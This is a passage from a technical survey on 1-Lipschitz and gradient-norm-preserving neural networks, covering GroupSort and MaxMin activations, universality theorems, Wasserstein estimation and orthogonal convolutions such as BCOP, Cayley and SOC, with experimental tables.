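The step keeps the singular vectors of A and changes each singular value s to (3s − s³)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.688, then 0.869, 0.975 and 0.999. Repeating the step converges to the orthogonal matrix closest to A. Small singular values take longer to reach 1 because they grow by a factor of only about 1.5 per step, and a singular value of exactly zero stays at zero.

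The algorithm converges if no singular value starts above 1, and scaling the matrix first ensures this. The singular values then approach 1 from below, so stopping early leaves the slope below 1 in some directions but keeps the 1-Lipschitz guarantee.

Each step is differentiable, so training can adjust an unconstrained matrix and backpropagate through the orthonormalization. Anil and colleagues found that two or three steps per forward pass were enough during most of training, with 15 or more at the end. The matrix products are slow. Three steps on a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix took 0.059 seconds, compared with 0.0011 seconds for a variant that uses only matrix-vector products. But the variant's computation triples with every step, and at ten steps it was slower than the original. After training, the program stores the final orthogonal matrices, so using the network requires no extra computation.

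Spectral normalization takes less computation than Björck orthonormalization. It estimates the largest singular value and divides the whole matrix by it, which turns singular values of 4, 2 and 1 into 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The layer is then 1-Lipschitz, but the method does not push the smaller values up to 1. They could all equal 1 in principle, though Anil and colleagues report that this rarely happens. When they trained networks with three hidden layers of 512 units to fit high-dimensional cones, the Björck networks came closer to the target and needed fewer training steps than the spectrally normalized ones. The gap widened as the input dimension grew.

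Parseval networks (2017) also push all singular values towards 1. After each weight update, they apply a weaker Björck step, commonly with a coefficient of 0.0003 instead of 0.5. One such step moves a singular value of 0.5 to about 0.5001, so the weights can be far from orthogonal when training stops.

### Fitting cones

The 2019 experiments compared activations in small fully connected networks under the same weight constraint. The first test used the cone of slope 1 from the ReLU experiment described earlier, where the best possible score is 1.00.

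| Activation | 128 inputs, 3 layers | 128 inputs, 7 layers | 512 inputs, 3 layers | 512 inputs, 7 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Maxout | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| FullSort | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Maxout preserves gradient norm better than ReLU, but networks that use it can still lose some. It keeps only one value per group, so the next weight matrix has to expand the output back to full width, and a matrix with more outputs than inputs cannot preserve the norm of every gradient during backpropagation.

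Anil and colleagues call it surprising that shallow FullSort networks fit the cone so easily, and high-dimensional geometry offers an explanation. Random points on a sphere in 512 dimensions all have coordinates with nearly the same bell-shaped distribution, so sorting the coordinates of any of them gives nearly the same vector v. A network that sorts its input and takes the inner product with v, scaled to length 1, therefore computes almost exactly the distance from the centre. The same construction with a single MaxMin layer gives only about 0.56 of that distance, because sorting within pairs leaves most of the variation in place. More MaxMin layers come closer to a full sort, which fits the improvement with depth in the table.

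A cone has slope 1 everywhere, so this test suits GNP networks unusually well. In a second test, with three cones side by side in the plane, networks without GNP activations produced flatter cones, and training them toward steeper slopes also distorted the shape of the function. Multiplying their output by a constant cannot correct this distortion.

### Estimating Wasserstein distances

The Wasserstein distance between two probability distributions is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one into the other. It also equals the largest possible difference between the average of a 1-Lipschitz function f on the first distribution and its average on the second. Any 1-Lipschitz network therefore gives a lower bound on the distance, and a more expressive network can give a higher one. The best f has slope 1 almost everywhere, so any slope the network loses lowers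 the estimate.

Anil and colleagues trained image generators on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and froze them. They then trained separate networks, three layers deep and 720 units wide, to estimate the distance between generated and real images.

| Activation | MNIST, spectral normalization | MNIST, Björck | CIFAR-10, spectral normalization | CIFAR-10, Björck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.95 | 1.40 | 1.12 | 1.39 |
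| Maxout | 1.20 | 1.95 | 1.40 | 1.76 |
| MaxMin | 1.36 | 2.16 | 1.62 | 2.08 |
| GroupSort, groups of 4 | 1.64 | 2.31 | 1.63 | 2.17 |
| GroupSort, groups of 9 | 1.70 | 2.31 | 1.41 | 2.23 |

The true distances are unknown, so the table can only rank the networks. On MNIST, replacing ReLU with MaxMin raises the estimate from 0.95 to 1.36, and replacing spectral normalization with Björck raises it from 0.95 to 1.40. Doing both raises it to 2.16. This gain of 1.21 is larger than the two separate gains combined, as expected if one component that loses gradient norm is enough to shrink the gradient. Larger groups help a little with orthogonal weights, but with spectral normalization on CIFAR-10, groups of nine did worse than pairs.

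### Classification, training difficulty and cost

The advantage is smaller in classification. On MNIST with Björck weights, MaxMin misclassified 1.25 per cent of test images, ReLU 1.54 per cent, and GroupSort with groups of four 1.43 per cent. FullSort, which sorts the entire layer, misclassified 2.06 per cent, and 3.53 per cent without any constraint on the weights. Anil and colleagues remark that FullSort is often harder to train than MaxMin, even though it can represent some functions more compactly. These classification results support Chernodub and Nowicki's preference for pairs, but the Wasserstein estimates do not.

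There is little reason to prefer MaxMin to ReLU without a Lipschitz constraint. An ordinary wide residual network reached 94.57 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with MaxMin and 95.29 per cent with ReLU. Anil and colleagues also tested MaxMin against ℓ∞ perturbations, which SortNet later addressed as well. They proved that GroupSort networks are universal approximators when the weights obey an ∞-norm constraint, but left open whether this also holds under a spectral-norm constraint.

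Sorting n units in groups of k takes on the order of n log k operations. Anil and colleagues found this computation negligible compared with the rest of training when they used PyTorch's built-in sorting routine. MaxMin needs one comparison per pair. A straightforward version that computes the maxima and minima separately takes about twice as much computation as Maxout, and a dedicated routine can be as fast as ReLU.

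### Bounding networks whose weights are not orthogonal

Many MaxMin networks have unconstrained weights, and for them the product of the layers' spectral norms is a loose bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. LipSDP, a method from 2019, finds tighter bounds by solving an optimisation problem over all layers at once. It requires each unit's output to change by between 0 and 1 times the change in that unit's own input. MaxMin violates this condition, because a unit's output can change when only its partner's input does.

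One way around the problem is to write MaxMin in terms of ReLU:

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

min(x₁, x₂) = x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

Pauli, Havens and colleagues (2024), in *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP Beyond Slope-Restricted Activations*, show that LipSDP then gives a Lipschitz bound of √2 for a single MaxMin layer, although the true constant is 1. Their extension instead uses the facts that sorting never increases the distance between two inputs and leaves the sum of each group unchanged. They derive similar conditions for Householder activations.

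They tested the extension on MaxMin networks trained on MNIST without norm constraints. For a network of eight layers with 32 units each, the upper bound on the Lipschitz constant was 780 from the product of spectral norms, 1,078 from going through ReLU, and 401 from the extended method, which took about a minute on a laptop. The steepest gradient in a sample of 200,000 random inputs was 113, so the true constant is between 113 and 401. For 18 layers of the same width, the extended method gave a bound of 17,432 and the product of spectral norms gave 73,405, but the steepest sampled gradient was only 267.

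## What GroupSort networks can approximate

Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function, but only under a constraint on the rows of the weight matrices. The proof does not cover networks with spectral-norm constraints or orthogonal weights, which are used in most of their experiments and in most work on certified accuracy against Euclidean perturbations.

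### The theorem and its conditions

The theorem concerns fully connected networks with MaxMin activations and one output. The inputs come from a closed and bounded set X, and a p-norm measures the distance between them. For p = 2 this is Euclidean length, for p = ∞ the largest absolute coordinate, and for p = 1 the sum of the absolute coordinates. The weights must meet two conditions:

- The first weight matrix has (p,∞) norm 1.
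- Every later weight matrix has ∞-norm 1.

The (p,∞) norm of a matrix W is the largest absolute value that a coordinate of Wx can take when x has p-norm 1. For p = 2 it equals the Euclidean length of the longest row. For p = ∞ it is the ordinary ∞-norm, the largest sum of absolute values in a row, and for p = 1 it is the largest absolute entry. A bound on the (p,∞) norm constrains each row separately.

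For any 1-Lipschitz function g on X and any ε > 0, some network of this kind is within ε of g at every point of X. These networks are also 1-Lipschitz. If two inputs are a distance t apart, each coordinate of the first layer's output differs by at most t. Neither sorting nor multiplying by a matrix with ∞-norm 1 can increase the largest difference between corresponding coordinates, so the final outputs differ by at most t.

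### From two points to the whole domain

The proof uses a version of the Stone-Weierstrass theorem, a classical result on when a family of functions can approximate all others. A set of functions is a lattice if it contains the pointwise maximum and minimum of any two of its members. This version of the theorem states that a lattice of 1-Lipschitz functions can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on X if it separates points. Separating points here means that for any two points x and y, and any two values a and b with |a − b| ≤ ‖x − y‖, some member of the lattice equals a at x and b at y.

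A linear function is enough to separate points. In the Euclidean case, let u be the unit vector from x towards y, and take

f(z) = a + ((b − a)/‖y − x‖) · u·(z − x).

This function equals a at x and b at y, and its weight vector has length |b − a|/‖y − x‖ ≤ 1. The theorem requires a length of exactly 1. With two or more inputs, adding a component perpendicular to u to the weight vector brings its length to 1 without changing the function's value at x or y.

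The lemma then lets us combine linear functions into an approximation of g. Anil and colleagues use a compactness argument that does not give the number of functions. Because the functions are all 1-Lipschitz, we can instead use a grid of points x₁, …, x_N such that every point of X lies within ε/2 of at least one of them.

1. For each pair i, j, take a linear function fᵢⱼ that agrees with g at xᵢ and at xⱼ.
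2. For each i, let Fᵢ be the minimum of fᵢⱼ over all j. Moving ε/2 away from xⱼ changes fᵢⱼ and g by at most ε/2 each, so fᵢⱼ exceeds g by at most ε there. Every point is close to some xⱼ, so Fᵢ ≤ g + ε everywhere. Fᵢ still equals g at xᵢ.
3. Let G be the maximum of all the Fᵢ. It is at most g + ε. Near xᵢ, the function Fᵢ is at least g − ε by the same reasoning, so G ≥ g − ε everywhere.

### Two networks side by side

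It remains to show that MaxMin networks form a lattice. Let f and g be two networks of the same depth. Placing the first weight matrix of f on top of that of g gives a layer that computes the first layers of both. For the later layers, block-diagonal matrices

[A 0; 0 B]

keep the two computations apart, where A belongs to f and B to g. The combined network ends with the pair (f(x), g(x)). MaxMin sorts the pair, and a final row (1, 0) or (0, 1) picks out the maximum or the minimum. If one network has fewer layers, identity matrices can fill the gap, because sorting a sorted pair changes nothing.

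Stacking preserves the row conditions because every row of the new matrices is a row of an old one, possibly with extra zeros. The choice of norm matters here. The activation also matters, because ReLU can only produce the maximum through a difference, as in g + ReLU(f − g), and the row (1, −1) that computes f − g has an absolute sum of 2. Anil and colleagues note that Maxout would also complete the proof.

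For p = ∞ they extend the result to networks with several outputs, measuring the distance between outputs by the largest coordinate as well.

### Why the proof fails for spectral norms

Suppose that f and g are linear functions of two inputs, with weight rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Each row has length 1, so each network meets a spectral-norm constraint. The stacked matrix is

W = [1 0; 0.6 0.8].

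Its singular values are √1.6 ≈ 1.265 and √0.4 ≈ 0.632, so its spectral norm exceeds 1. Dividing W by 1.265 restores the constraint, but the network then computes max(f, g)/1.265, whose slope is 0.79. With two identical rows the factor would be √2, and with the N² linear functions of the lemma it could be as large as N. This problem arises only in the first layer, because both networks read the same input there. The block-diagonal matrices satisfy the constraint, since their spectral norm is the larger of the two blocks' norms.

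The failure of this construction does not rule out universality. The maximum of x and −x is |x|, and stacking the rows 1 and −1 gives a spectral norm of √2, which exceeds the limit of 1. Yet the MaxMin network described earlier computes |x| under the spectral-norm constraint by using both sorted values instead of discarding one. Anil and colleagues reported that their experiments had found no Lipschitz function that their spectral-norm networks could not approximate. Prach and Lampert later proved that MaxMin networks under this constraint cannot represent a simple function of one variable, discussed in the section on the N-activation.

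The common claim that GroupSort networks are universal is therefore true under the row constraints but does not carry over to spectral norms. The confusion comes from the conclusion of the 2019 paper, which states that GroupSort networks with orthonormal weight matrices can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function. The paper's theorem does not prove this, and earlier examples showed that neither the row constraints nor the spectral-norm constraint implies the other.

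A classifier for Euclidean perturbations can use the networks that the theorem covers, but with a smaller certified radius. If each class score is a 1-Lipschitz function of the input, moving the input by ε can shrink the gap between two scores by up to 2ε. The certified radius for a margin M is then M/2 instead of M/√2, about 29 per cent smaller.

### Piecewise linear functions, exactly

Tanielian, Sangnier and Biau (2021), in *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks*, showed that MaxMin networks can exactly represent every piecewise linear 1-Lipschitz function. They work with Euclidean inputs and nearly the same constraints. The rows of the first matrix have length at most 1, the later matrices have ∞-norm at most 1, and a fixed constant limits the size of the biases.

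The proof uses a known formula for such a function with linear pieces ℓ₁, …, ℓₘ:

f = max over k of ( min over i in Sₖ of ℓᵢ ),

where each Sₖ is a set of pieces. Since f is 1-Lipschitz, the gradient of each piece has length at most 1, so each piece fits into one row of the first weight matrix. MaxMin layers then take the minima and the maxima two at a time.

If the regions on which f is linear are all convex, m groups Sₖ are enough, and the network needs at most 2⌈log₂ m⌉ + 1 weight matrices and 3m² + m − 1 hidden units, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If some regions are not convex, the number of groups can be much larger, because it depends on how many parts the space splits into when it is divided according to the ordering of the pieces by value. On the real line the regions are intervals, so the convex case always applies.

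These counts are upper limits, and some functions need far fewer units. For 32 pieces on the line, the general bound is 3,103 units, but a regular zigzag needs only ten, because each fold u → |u| = max(u, −u) takes two units and doubles the number of pieces. Tanielian and colleagues prove a lower bound that grows only with the logarithm of m and is about 5 for 32 pieces.

They also trained networks of width 50 on a 32-piece function. The worst-case error fell as the depth rose from 2 to 20, and the fit at depth 20 was almost perfect. In another test, networks learned the 1-Lipschitz curve sin(15x)/15 from 100 noisy samples. Unconstrained ReLU networks overfitted, with a Lipschitz constant close to 2.7, and ReLU networks with orthonormal weights did worse than GroupSort because their slopes stayed far below 1. The GroupSort networks in these experiments also had orthonormal weights, which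 do not satisfy the paper's constraint on the rows, so the results provide little evidence about the theorems. They do add to the evidence that MaxMin networks with orthonormal weights fit many functions well.

### Two sorts are enough

The network in the universality proof gets deeper as the approximation gets finer, because each pairwise maximum or minimum takes another layer. Cohen, Huster and Cohen (2019), in *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks*, showed that the depth can stay fixed if the activation sorts the whole layer. On a closed and bounded domain, FullSort networks with three weight matrices and two sorts can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output. Each matrix has ∞-norm 1, and the distance between inputs is the largest coordinate difference.

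The construction uses the formula from the previous section with the minimum and the maximum exchanged. Take

f = min( max(ℓ₁, ℓ₂), max(ℓ₃, ℓ₄) )

and suppose that no piece ever exceeds 2 in absolute value. At some input the pieces have the values 0.3, −0.2, 0.5 and 0.1.

1. The first layer computes the pieces and adds a bias of 4 to the first pair and 8 to the second, which gives 4.3, 3.8, 8.5 and 8.1.
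2. FullSort puts them in ascending order: 3.8, 4.3, 8.1, 8.5. The biases keep the pairs apart, so the largest value of each pair is always in the same place.
3. The second layer picks the second and fourth values and removes the biases, leaving 0.3 and 0.5.
4. FullSort sorts these two, and the output layer picks the smaller, 0.3.

The published proof that such functions separate points has a small error. It uses the weight vector (x − y)/‖x − y‖, where ‖x − y‖ is the largest absolute coordinate of x − y. If x − y = (1, 1), this vector is (1, 1), whose absolute values sum to 2, which violates the constraint. The proof works if the weight vector uses only the coordinate in which x and y differ most.

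Whether a single sort is enough remains unproven. After one sort, the output is a weighted sum of the sorted values, with the same weights for every input. Cohen and colleagues found that the two-layer FullSort networks they trained could not fit a surface made of three planes, while a three-layer network could. They note that this is not a proof.

They also trained classifiers, penalizing the product of the layer norms instead of imposing a hard constraint. On two interleaved spirals in the plane, they compared each network's proven Lipschitz bound with its steepest gradient on a fine grid.

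| Network | Proven bound | Steepest gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 9.22 | 2.91 | 3.17 |
| MaxMin, 4 layers | 10.77 | 3.90 | 2.76 |
| FullSort, 2 layers | 5.85 | 4.16 | 1.41 |
| GroupSort, groups of 10, 3 layers | 6.36 | 5.29 | 1.20 |

MaxMin networks are universal under this norm, but the four-layer one left most of its Lipschitz bound unused, so training may not find a function that the network can represent. On MNIST the best network against ℓ∞ perturbations had only two layers, although the theory favours three. Cohen and colleagues saw no overfitting in any experiment and concluded that the difficulty lies in optimisation.

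### How size grows as the error shrinks

The universality theorem gives no network sizes, and neither does the three-layer result. For functions of one variable, the exact representation of piecewise linear functions provides them. Divide the interval from 0 to 1 into 2^m equal parts and connect the values of g at the division points by straight lines. The result is 1-Lipschitz and differs from g by at most 2^−m, and a MaxMin network can represent it exactly. Tanielian and colleagues also give a smaller bound for convex functions, which need only maxima:

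| Error at most | Weight matrices, any g | Hidden units at most, any g | Weight matrices, convex g | Hidden units at most, convex g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 5 | 51 | 3 | 7 |
| 1/8 | 7 | 199 | 4 | 15 |
| 1/16 | 9 | 783 | 5 | 31 |
| 1/32 | 11 | 3,103 | 6 | 63 |

Halving the error takes two more layers and about four times as many units for a general function, but one more layer and twice as many units for a convex function.

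The function x²/2 shows what the smallest convex network in the table looks like. It has slope x, so it is 1-Lipschitz on the interval. Connecting its values at 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1 gives the maximum of four lines:

x/8, 3x/8 − 1/16, 5x/8 − 3/16, 7x/8 − 3/8.

Four units compute the lines, MaxMin sorts their values in two pairs, two more units receive the larger value of each pair, and a second MaxMin finds the maximum. At x = 0.6 the lines have the values 0.075, 0.1625, 0.1875 and 0.15, so the output is 0.1875, while the true value is 0.18. The error never exceeds 1/128, compared with the guaranteed 1/4, because this function is smooth and the guarantee must also hold for jagged ones. The first weight matrix is the column (1/8, 3/8, 5/8, 7/8), which has length 1.146 and therefore violates the spectral-norm constraint, although every row meets the row constraint.

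For functions of d ≥ 2 variables on the unit cube, Tanielian and colleagues state that an error of ε takes a depth of order d² log₂(2√d/ε) and on the order of (2√d/ε)^(d²) units. Their proof again connects values of g by linear pieces, this time over triangles and their higher-dimensional analogues, and these pieces can be steeper than g. For example, a 1-Lipschitz function can take the values 0, 1 and 1 at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the plane through these values is x₁ + x₂, which has slope √2. The constrained network cannot represent such a piece, so the proof has a gap.

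The rate is still correct, because the lemma behind the universality theorem yields a smaller network. Cubes of side ε/√d have corners at distance ε/2 from their centres, so N = ⌈√d/ε⌉^d centres are enough. The lemma needs N² linear functions, all with slope at most 1, and taking the minima and maxima in pairs gives fewer than 2N² units in total if N is a power of two. The exponent is then 2d instead of d², and 2d ≤ d² for d ≥ 2.

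Even the smaller count grows quickly with the dimension. An error of 0.1 requires 100 linear functions for one variable, 50,625 for two and about 34 million for three, and an MNIST image has 784 variables. These bounds apply to the hardest functions in the class and do not explain why networks of ordinary size work on images. Tanielian and colleagues point out that unconstrained ReLU networks need fewer units, roughly ε^−d, but these networks need not be 1-Lipschitz.

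Larger groups reduce the depth, since one sort finds the maximum of k values. Tanielian and colleagues conclude that for one variable, groups of size 1/ε reduce the number of units from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε, with only three weight matrices. However, they don't count the units that compute the linear functions. The first hidden layer sorts 1/ε groups of 1/ε units, so it already has 1/ε² units. At an error of 1/32, it has 1,024 units, and the second layer has 32. The same construction with pairs needs 2,046 units and 11 weight matrices, so the larger groups remove most of the depth and about half of the units.

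### Solving differential equations

A proof about a numerical method sometimes needs a network that is both accurate and provably Lipschitz, and GroupSort networks of known size can meet both requirements. Han, Ji and Xv (2026), in *Deep backward multistep high-order regression methods*, study semilinear parabolic equations, which describe how quantities such as temperatures or option prices change over time and can have many space variables. The method starts from the known solution at the final time and works backwards through N time steps. At each step it trains a neural network to predict the solution from values given by the networks for later times.

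Han and colleagues' general error bound has three parts, which come from the time steps, random sampling and how well the networks can approximate the required functions. To control the last part, they restrict the networks to GroupSort networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant in the space variables. They then show that, if the equation's nonlinear term does not depend on the gradient of the solution, the error shrinks like the J-th power of the step length, where J is the number of later steps the method uses.

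The required networks have a depth of order d², for d > 1 space variables, and a number of units of order

(2√d · N^(J+1+(2J+2)/δ))^(d²−1),

where δ measures how well the network outputs avoid extreme values. For J = 1, δ = 4, three space variables and ten time steps, this is about 2 × 10²⁸, up to a constant factor. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not remove the dependence on dimension. They also assume that training finds the best possible network at every step. Each of their three neural-network benchmarks violates at least one hypothesis of the analysis, so the benchmarks do not test the GroupSort theorem.

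### Monotone networks

The case p = 1 of the universality theorem has a use in networks whose output must never fall when certain inputs rise, as one might require of a credit score that depends on income. Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, obtain this property by adding a linear term to a Lipschitz network:

f(x) = g(x) + λ · (sum of the inputs that f must increase with).

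Here g is a GroupSort network, scaled so that none of its partial derivatives exceeds λ in absolute value. This is equivalent to g being λ-Lipschitz in the L1 norm. The slope of g in any chosen input is at least −λ, and the linear term adds λ, so the slope of f in that input is at least zero.

The construction can approximate any Lipschitz function that is monotone in the chosen inputs, provided λ is large enough. Let t be such a function, with slopes between 0 and 2λ in the chosen inputs and between −λ and λ in the others. Subtracting the linear term from t leaves a function whose slopes all lie between −λ and λ. By the universality theorem, a GroupSort network can approximate this remainder as closely as desired, and adding the linear term back gives a monotone approximation of t. A ReLU network with the same weight constraints would not always work as g, because it cannot approximate even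 the absolute value.

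## Training orthogonal convolutional networks with MaxMin

Most of the networks discussed so far are fully connected, so each unit takes input from the whole previous layer. Image classifiers usually use convolutions, which apply the same weights to a small window at every position in the image. MaxMin works in a convolutional layer without modification, but the gradient keeps its length only if the convolution is also orthogonal, and orthogonality is harder to achieve for a convolution than for a matrix.

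### Why orthogonal weights are not enough

A convolutional layer with 64 channels on a 32 by 32 grid has 65,536 units. Its kernel holds one 64 by 64 matrix for each position in the window. Because the layer is linear, a single matrix can also describe it. That matrix has about 4.3 billion entries, so running the Björck algorithm on it at every training step is impractical.

Rearranging the kernel into one small matrix and orthogonalizing that takes much less computation. But Prach and Lampert (2022) point out in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* that this does not generally make the convolution 1-Lipschitz when neighbouring windows overlap. For example, the kernel (1/√2, 1/√2) has norm 1. On one-channel signals that wrap around at their ends, convolving with it stretches the constant signal (1, 1, 1, 1) by a factor of √2 and maps (1, −1, 1, −1) to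 zero. Dividing the kernel by √2 restores the Lipschitz bound, but the convolution still maps the alternating signal to zero.

Li and colleagues call this method, with the division included, reshaped kernel orthogonalization (RKO). They also tested spectral normalization of the whole convolution, which can leave singular values below 1. For example, suppose training maximizes 2a + b, where a and b are the entries of a diagonal matrix and neither may exceed 1. The best choice is a = b = 1. But gradient steps raise a twice as fast as b, and dividing both by the larger one after each step leads to a = 1 and b = 0.5, where the process stops.

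Li and colleagues backpropagated through the division instead of applying it after each step, but the convolutions still shrank gradients considerably. Under both spectral normalization and RKO, training pushed many singular values of the convolution they examined to zero. The convolution removes any gradient component along the corresponding singular directions, whatever activation follows.

### Three orthogonal convolutions

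**BCOP** (Block Convolution Orthogonal Parameterization) is the construction of Li and colleagues. It assembles a kernel from small pieces that each preserve length. Each piece uses a symmetric projector, a matrix P that projects vectors onto a subspace. Let vᵢ be the vector of channel values at position i of a one-dimensional signal. The piece keeps the part of the vector inside the subspace in place and moves the rest by one position:

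outputᵢ = P vᵢ + (I − P) vᵢ₊₁.

The two terms are perpendicular, so the squared length of outputᵢ is ‖P vᵢ‖² + ‖(I − P) vᵢ₊₁‖². If the signal wraps around at its ends, summing these squared lengths over all positions gives the squared length of the input.

BCOP builds a k by k kernel in three steps:

1. The Björck algorithm turns a free matrix into an orthogonal matrix H.
2. The same algorithm produces k − 1 projectors for the horizontal direction and k − 1 for the vertical one.
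3. The program merges H and all the pieces into one kernel, which has the same effect as applying them one after another.

The set of orthogonal convolutions consists of separate parts with no continuous path between them. One reason is that the dimension of a projector's subspace is a whole number and cannot change gradually. Li and colleagues prove that one-dimensional orthogonal kernels of size K with n channels form 2(K − 1)n + 2 separate parts, which is 258 for K = 3 and n = 64. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so training cannot leave the part in which it starts. BCOP therefore fixes the dimension of every subspace at half the number of channels. With 2n channels, this one part can reproduce every convolution that the construction can build on n channels, but it needs four times as many parameters. BCOP still cannot represent some two-dimensional orthogonal convolutions.

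**The Cayley transform** produces orthogonal matrices from skew-symmetric ones, which satisfy Aᵀ = −A. Subtracting its transpose from any square matrix W gives such an A, and

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

is then orthogonal. For the two-by-two matrix A = [0 −a; a 0], Q is a rotation by the angle 2·arctan(a), which is a quarter turn for a = 1. No finite a gives a half turn, and more generally the transform cannot produce a matrix with the eigenvalue −1.

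Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, use the Fourier transform to apply the Cayley transform to convolutions. The Fourier transform splits a convolution that wraps around the image into a separate small matrix for each frequency, and the layer applies the Cayley transform to each matrix. The resulting kernel can be as large as the image. The matrix inversions take the most computation, because a 32 by 32 grid has 1,024 frequencies.

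**Skew Orthogonal Convolution (SOC)** uses the matrix exponential instead. The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is always orthogonal, and for the two-by-two example it is a rotation by a radians. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions*, prove that a convolution has a skew-symmetric matrix exactly when its kernel L is the difference between some kernel and its transpose, a copy with the window flipped and the input and output channels exchanged. Writing L ⋆ X for the convolution of L with the input X, the layer computes

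X + L ⋆ X + (L ⋆ L ⋆ X)/2! + (L ⋆ L ⋆ L ⋆ X)/3! + …

Stopping after k terms causes an error of at most ‖J‖ᵏ/k!, where J is the matrix of the convolution with L. If ‖J‖ is at most 1.8, the error after 12 terms is below 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. But computing 12 terms takes 11 convolutions, while an ordinary layer needs one.

Singla and Feizi compared SOC with BCOP on CIFAR-10 in LipConvnet-20, a 20-layer network they designed. SOC had 2.82 per cent higher clean accuracy and 3.91 per cent higher certified accuracy, and training took 54.6 per cent less time. With 30 or more layers, SOC's lead in accuracy was at least 10 per cent, although LipConvnets lose accuracy beyond 20 layers, as the section on Householder activations describes. This comparison of two orthogonal convolutions provides no evidence about the activation.

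### Swapping ReLU for MaxMin

In an experiment on estimating Wasserstein distances, Li and colleagues varied the activation and the convolution independently. They trained an image generator on STL-10 colour photographs, resized to 64 by 64 pixels, and then froze it. Separate networks with five convolutional layers estimated the distance between generated and real images. As in the dense experiments of Anil and colleagues, the estimates are lower bounds, so higher is better.

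| Convolution | ReLU | MaxMin | Gain from MaxMin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | 7.06 ± 0.72 | 7.39 ± 0.31 | 0.33 |
| RKO | 7.82 ± 0.21 | 8.95 ± 0.12 | 1.13 |
| BCOP | 8.28 ± 0.19 | 9.91 ± 0.11 | 1.63 |

The gain from MaxMin is about 20 per cent with BCOP, but with spectral normalization it is smaller than the variation between runs. The activation therefore matters more when the convolution loses less of the gradient, which agrees with the results for dense networks. BCOP with ReLU also scores lower than RKO with MaxMin, so an orthogonal convolution does not make up for an activation that loses gradient norm.

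The comparison is reasonably fair, because Li and colleagues chose the best of four learning rates for each activation. Even the best network cannot be strictly GNP, because its first layer expands 12,288 input values to 65,536 units.

Replacing ReLU with MaxMin may matter less in a classifier, which need not have slope 1 everywhere. Li and colleagues used MaxMin in all their classifiers because they reported that it worked best in practice, so their accuracy figures do not isolate its effect. In the dense MNIST classifiers of Anil and colleagues, MaxMin did only slightly better than ReLU.

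### Accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The larger classifier of Li and colleagues has four convolutional and three dense layers. The table compares it with a three-layer dense network and two variants of itself. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in per cent, with a certification radius of 1.58 for MNIST and 36/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
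| BCOP | 98.69 / 56.37 | 72.16 / 58.26 |
| BCOP, convolutions frozen at their starting values | 69.12 / 0.00 | 47.70 / 27.47 |
| Rescaled kernels, not orthogonal | 96.76 / 37.79 | 56.75 / 43.40 |
| Dense layers only | 98.71 / 54.46 | 62.60 / 49.97 |

On CIFAR-10, the convolutional network beats the dense one by 9.56 points of clean accuracy and 8.29 points of certified accuracy, with fewer than half as many parameters. On MNIST the two are nearly equal. Freezing the convolutions removes most of the certified accuracy, which shows that the orthogonal convolutions learn useful features.

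BCOP's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 7.66 points higher than that of the large network of Wong and colleagues, described in the background. However, the earlier network used ReLU, unconstrained weights, a different training objective and a different certification method, so the gain cannot be credited to MaxMin.

Li and colleagues also attacked their classifiers with projected gradient descent (PGD), which uses the gradient to search for an adversarial example within the allowed radius. On CIFAR-10, 64.12 per cent of images were classified correctly and survived the attack, while 58.26 per cent had a certificate. On MNIST the figures were 86.38 and 56.37 per cent. Each network's true robust accuracy lies between its two figures, so it is much less certain on MNIST.

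### Normalization, skip connections and padding

A GNP network cannot use several standard components of convolutional networks without changes. Batch normalization, for example, can stretch distances because it rescales each channel by its variation across a batch of images, so Li and colleagues removed it. They argue that GNP networks need it less because their Jacobians' singular values stay close to 1, which already makes training stable.

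*Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library of 1-Lipschitz layers in which batch centring replaces batch normalization. Batch centring subtracts the mean of each channel, as batch normalization does, but does not rescale the channel. At test time the mean is a fixed constant, so subtracting it does not change distances or gradients.

Skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, cause a deeper problem. If f is 1-Lipschitz, x + f(x) can have slope 2. Halving the sum restores the bound, but the backward pass then returns

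(g + Jᵀg)/2,

where J is the Jacobian of f. Neither g nor Jᵀg is longer than ‖g‖, and their average has length ‖g‖ only if they are equal. If this holds for every g, J is the identity matrix, so f only adds a constant to its input. A block that computes anything useful must lose some of the gradient.

Orthogonium offers several skip connections that keep the Lipschitz bound. Most average the two branches in some way, which can reduce the gradient norm. One instead splits the channels into two halves, applies the residual function f to one half and passes the other through unchanged, which preserves the gradient norm whenever f does. Convex potential layers, covered in their own section, build the activation into the residual step.

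Most networks surround the image with zeros so that the window can extend past its edges. Li and colleagues show that a single convolution padded with zeros can be orthogonal only if its kernel covers one position. Their networks, like those of Trockman and Kolter, instead wrap the window around to the opposite edge. Trockman and Kolter expect this to do little harm if the subjects of the images are centred.

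SOC avoids the restriction because it applies several convolutions in a row. Padding each one with zeros leaves the matrix of L skew-symmetric, so the exponential is still orthogonal. Singla and Feizi's proofs for SOC assume zero padding, although Boissin and colleagues write that they assume wrap-around padding.

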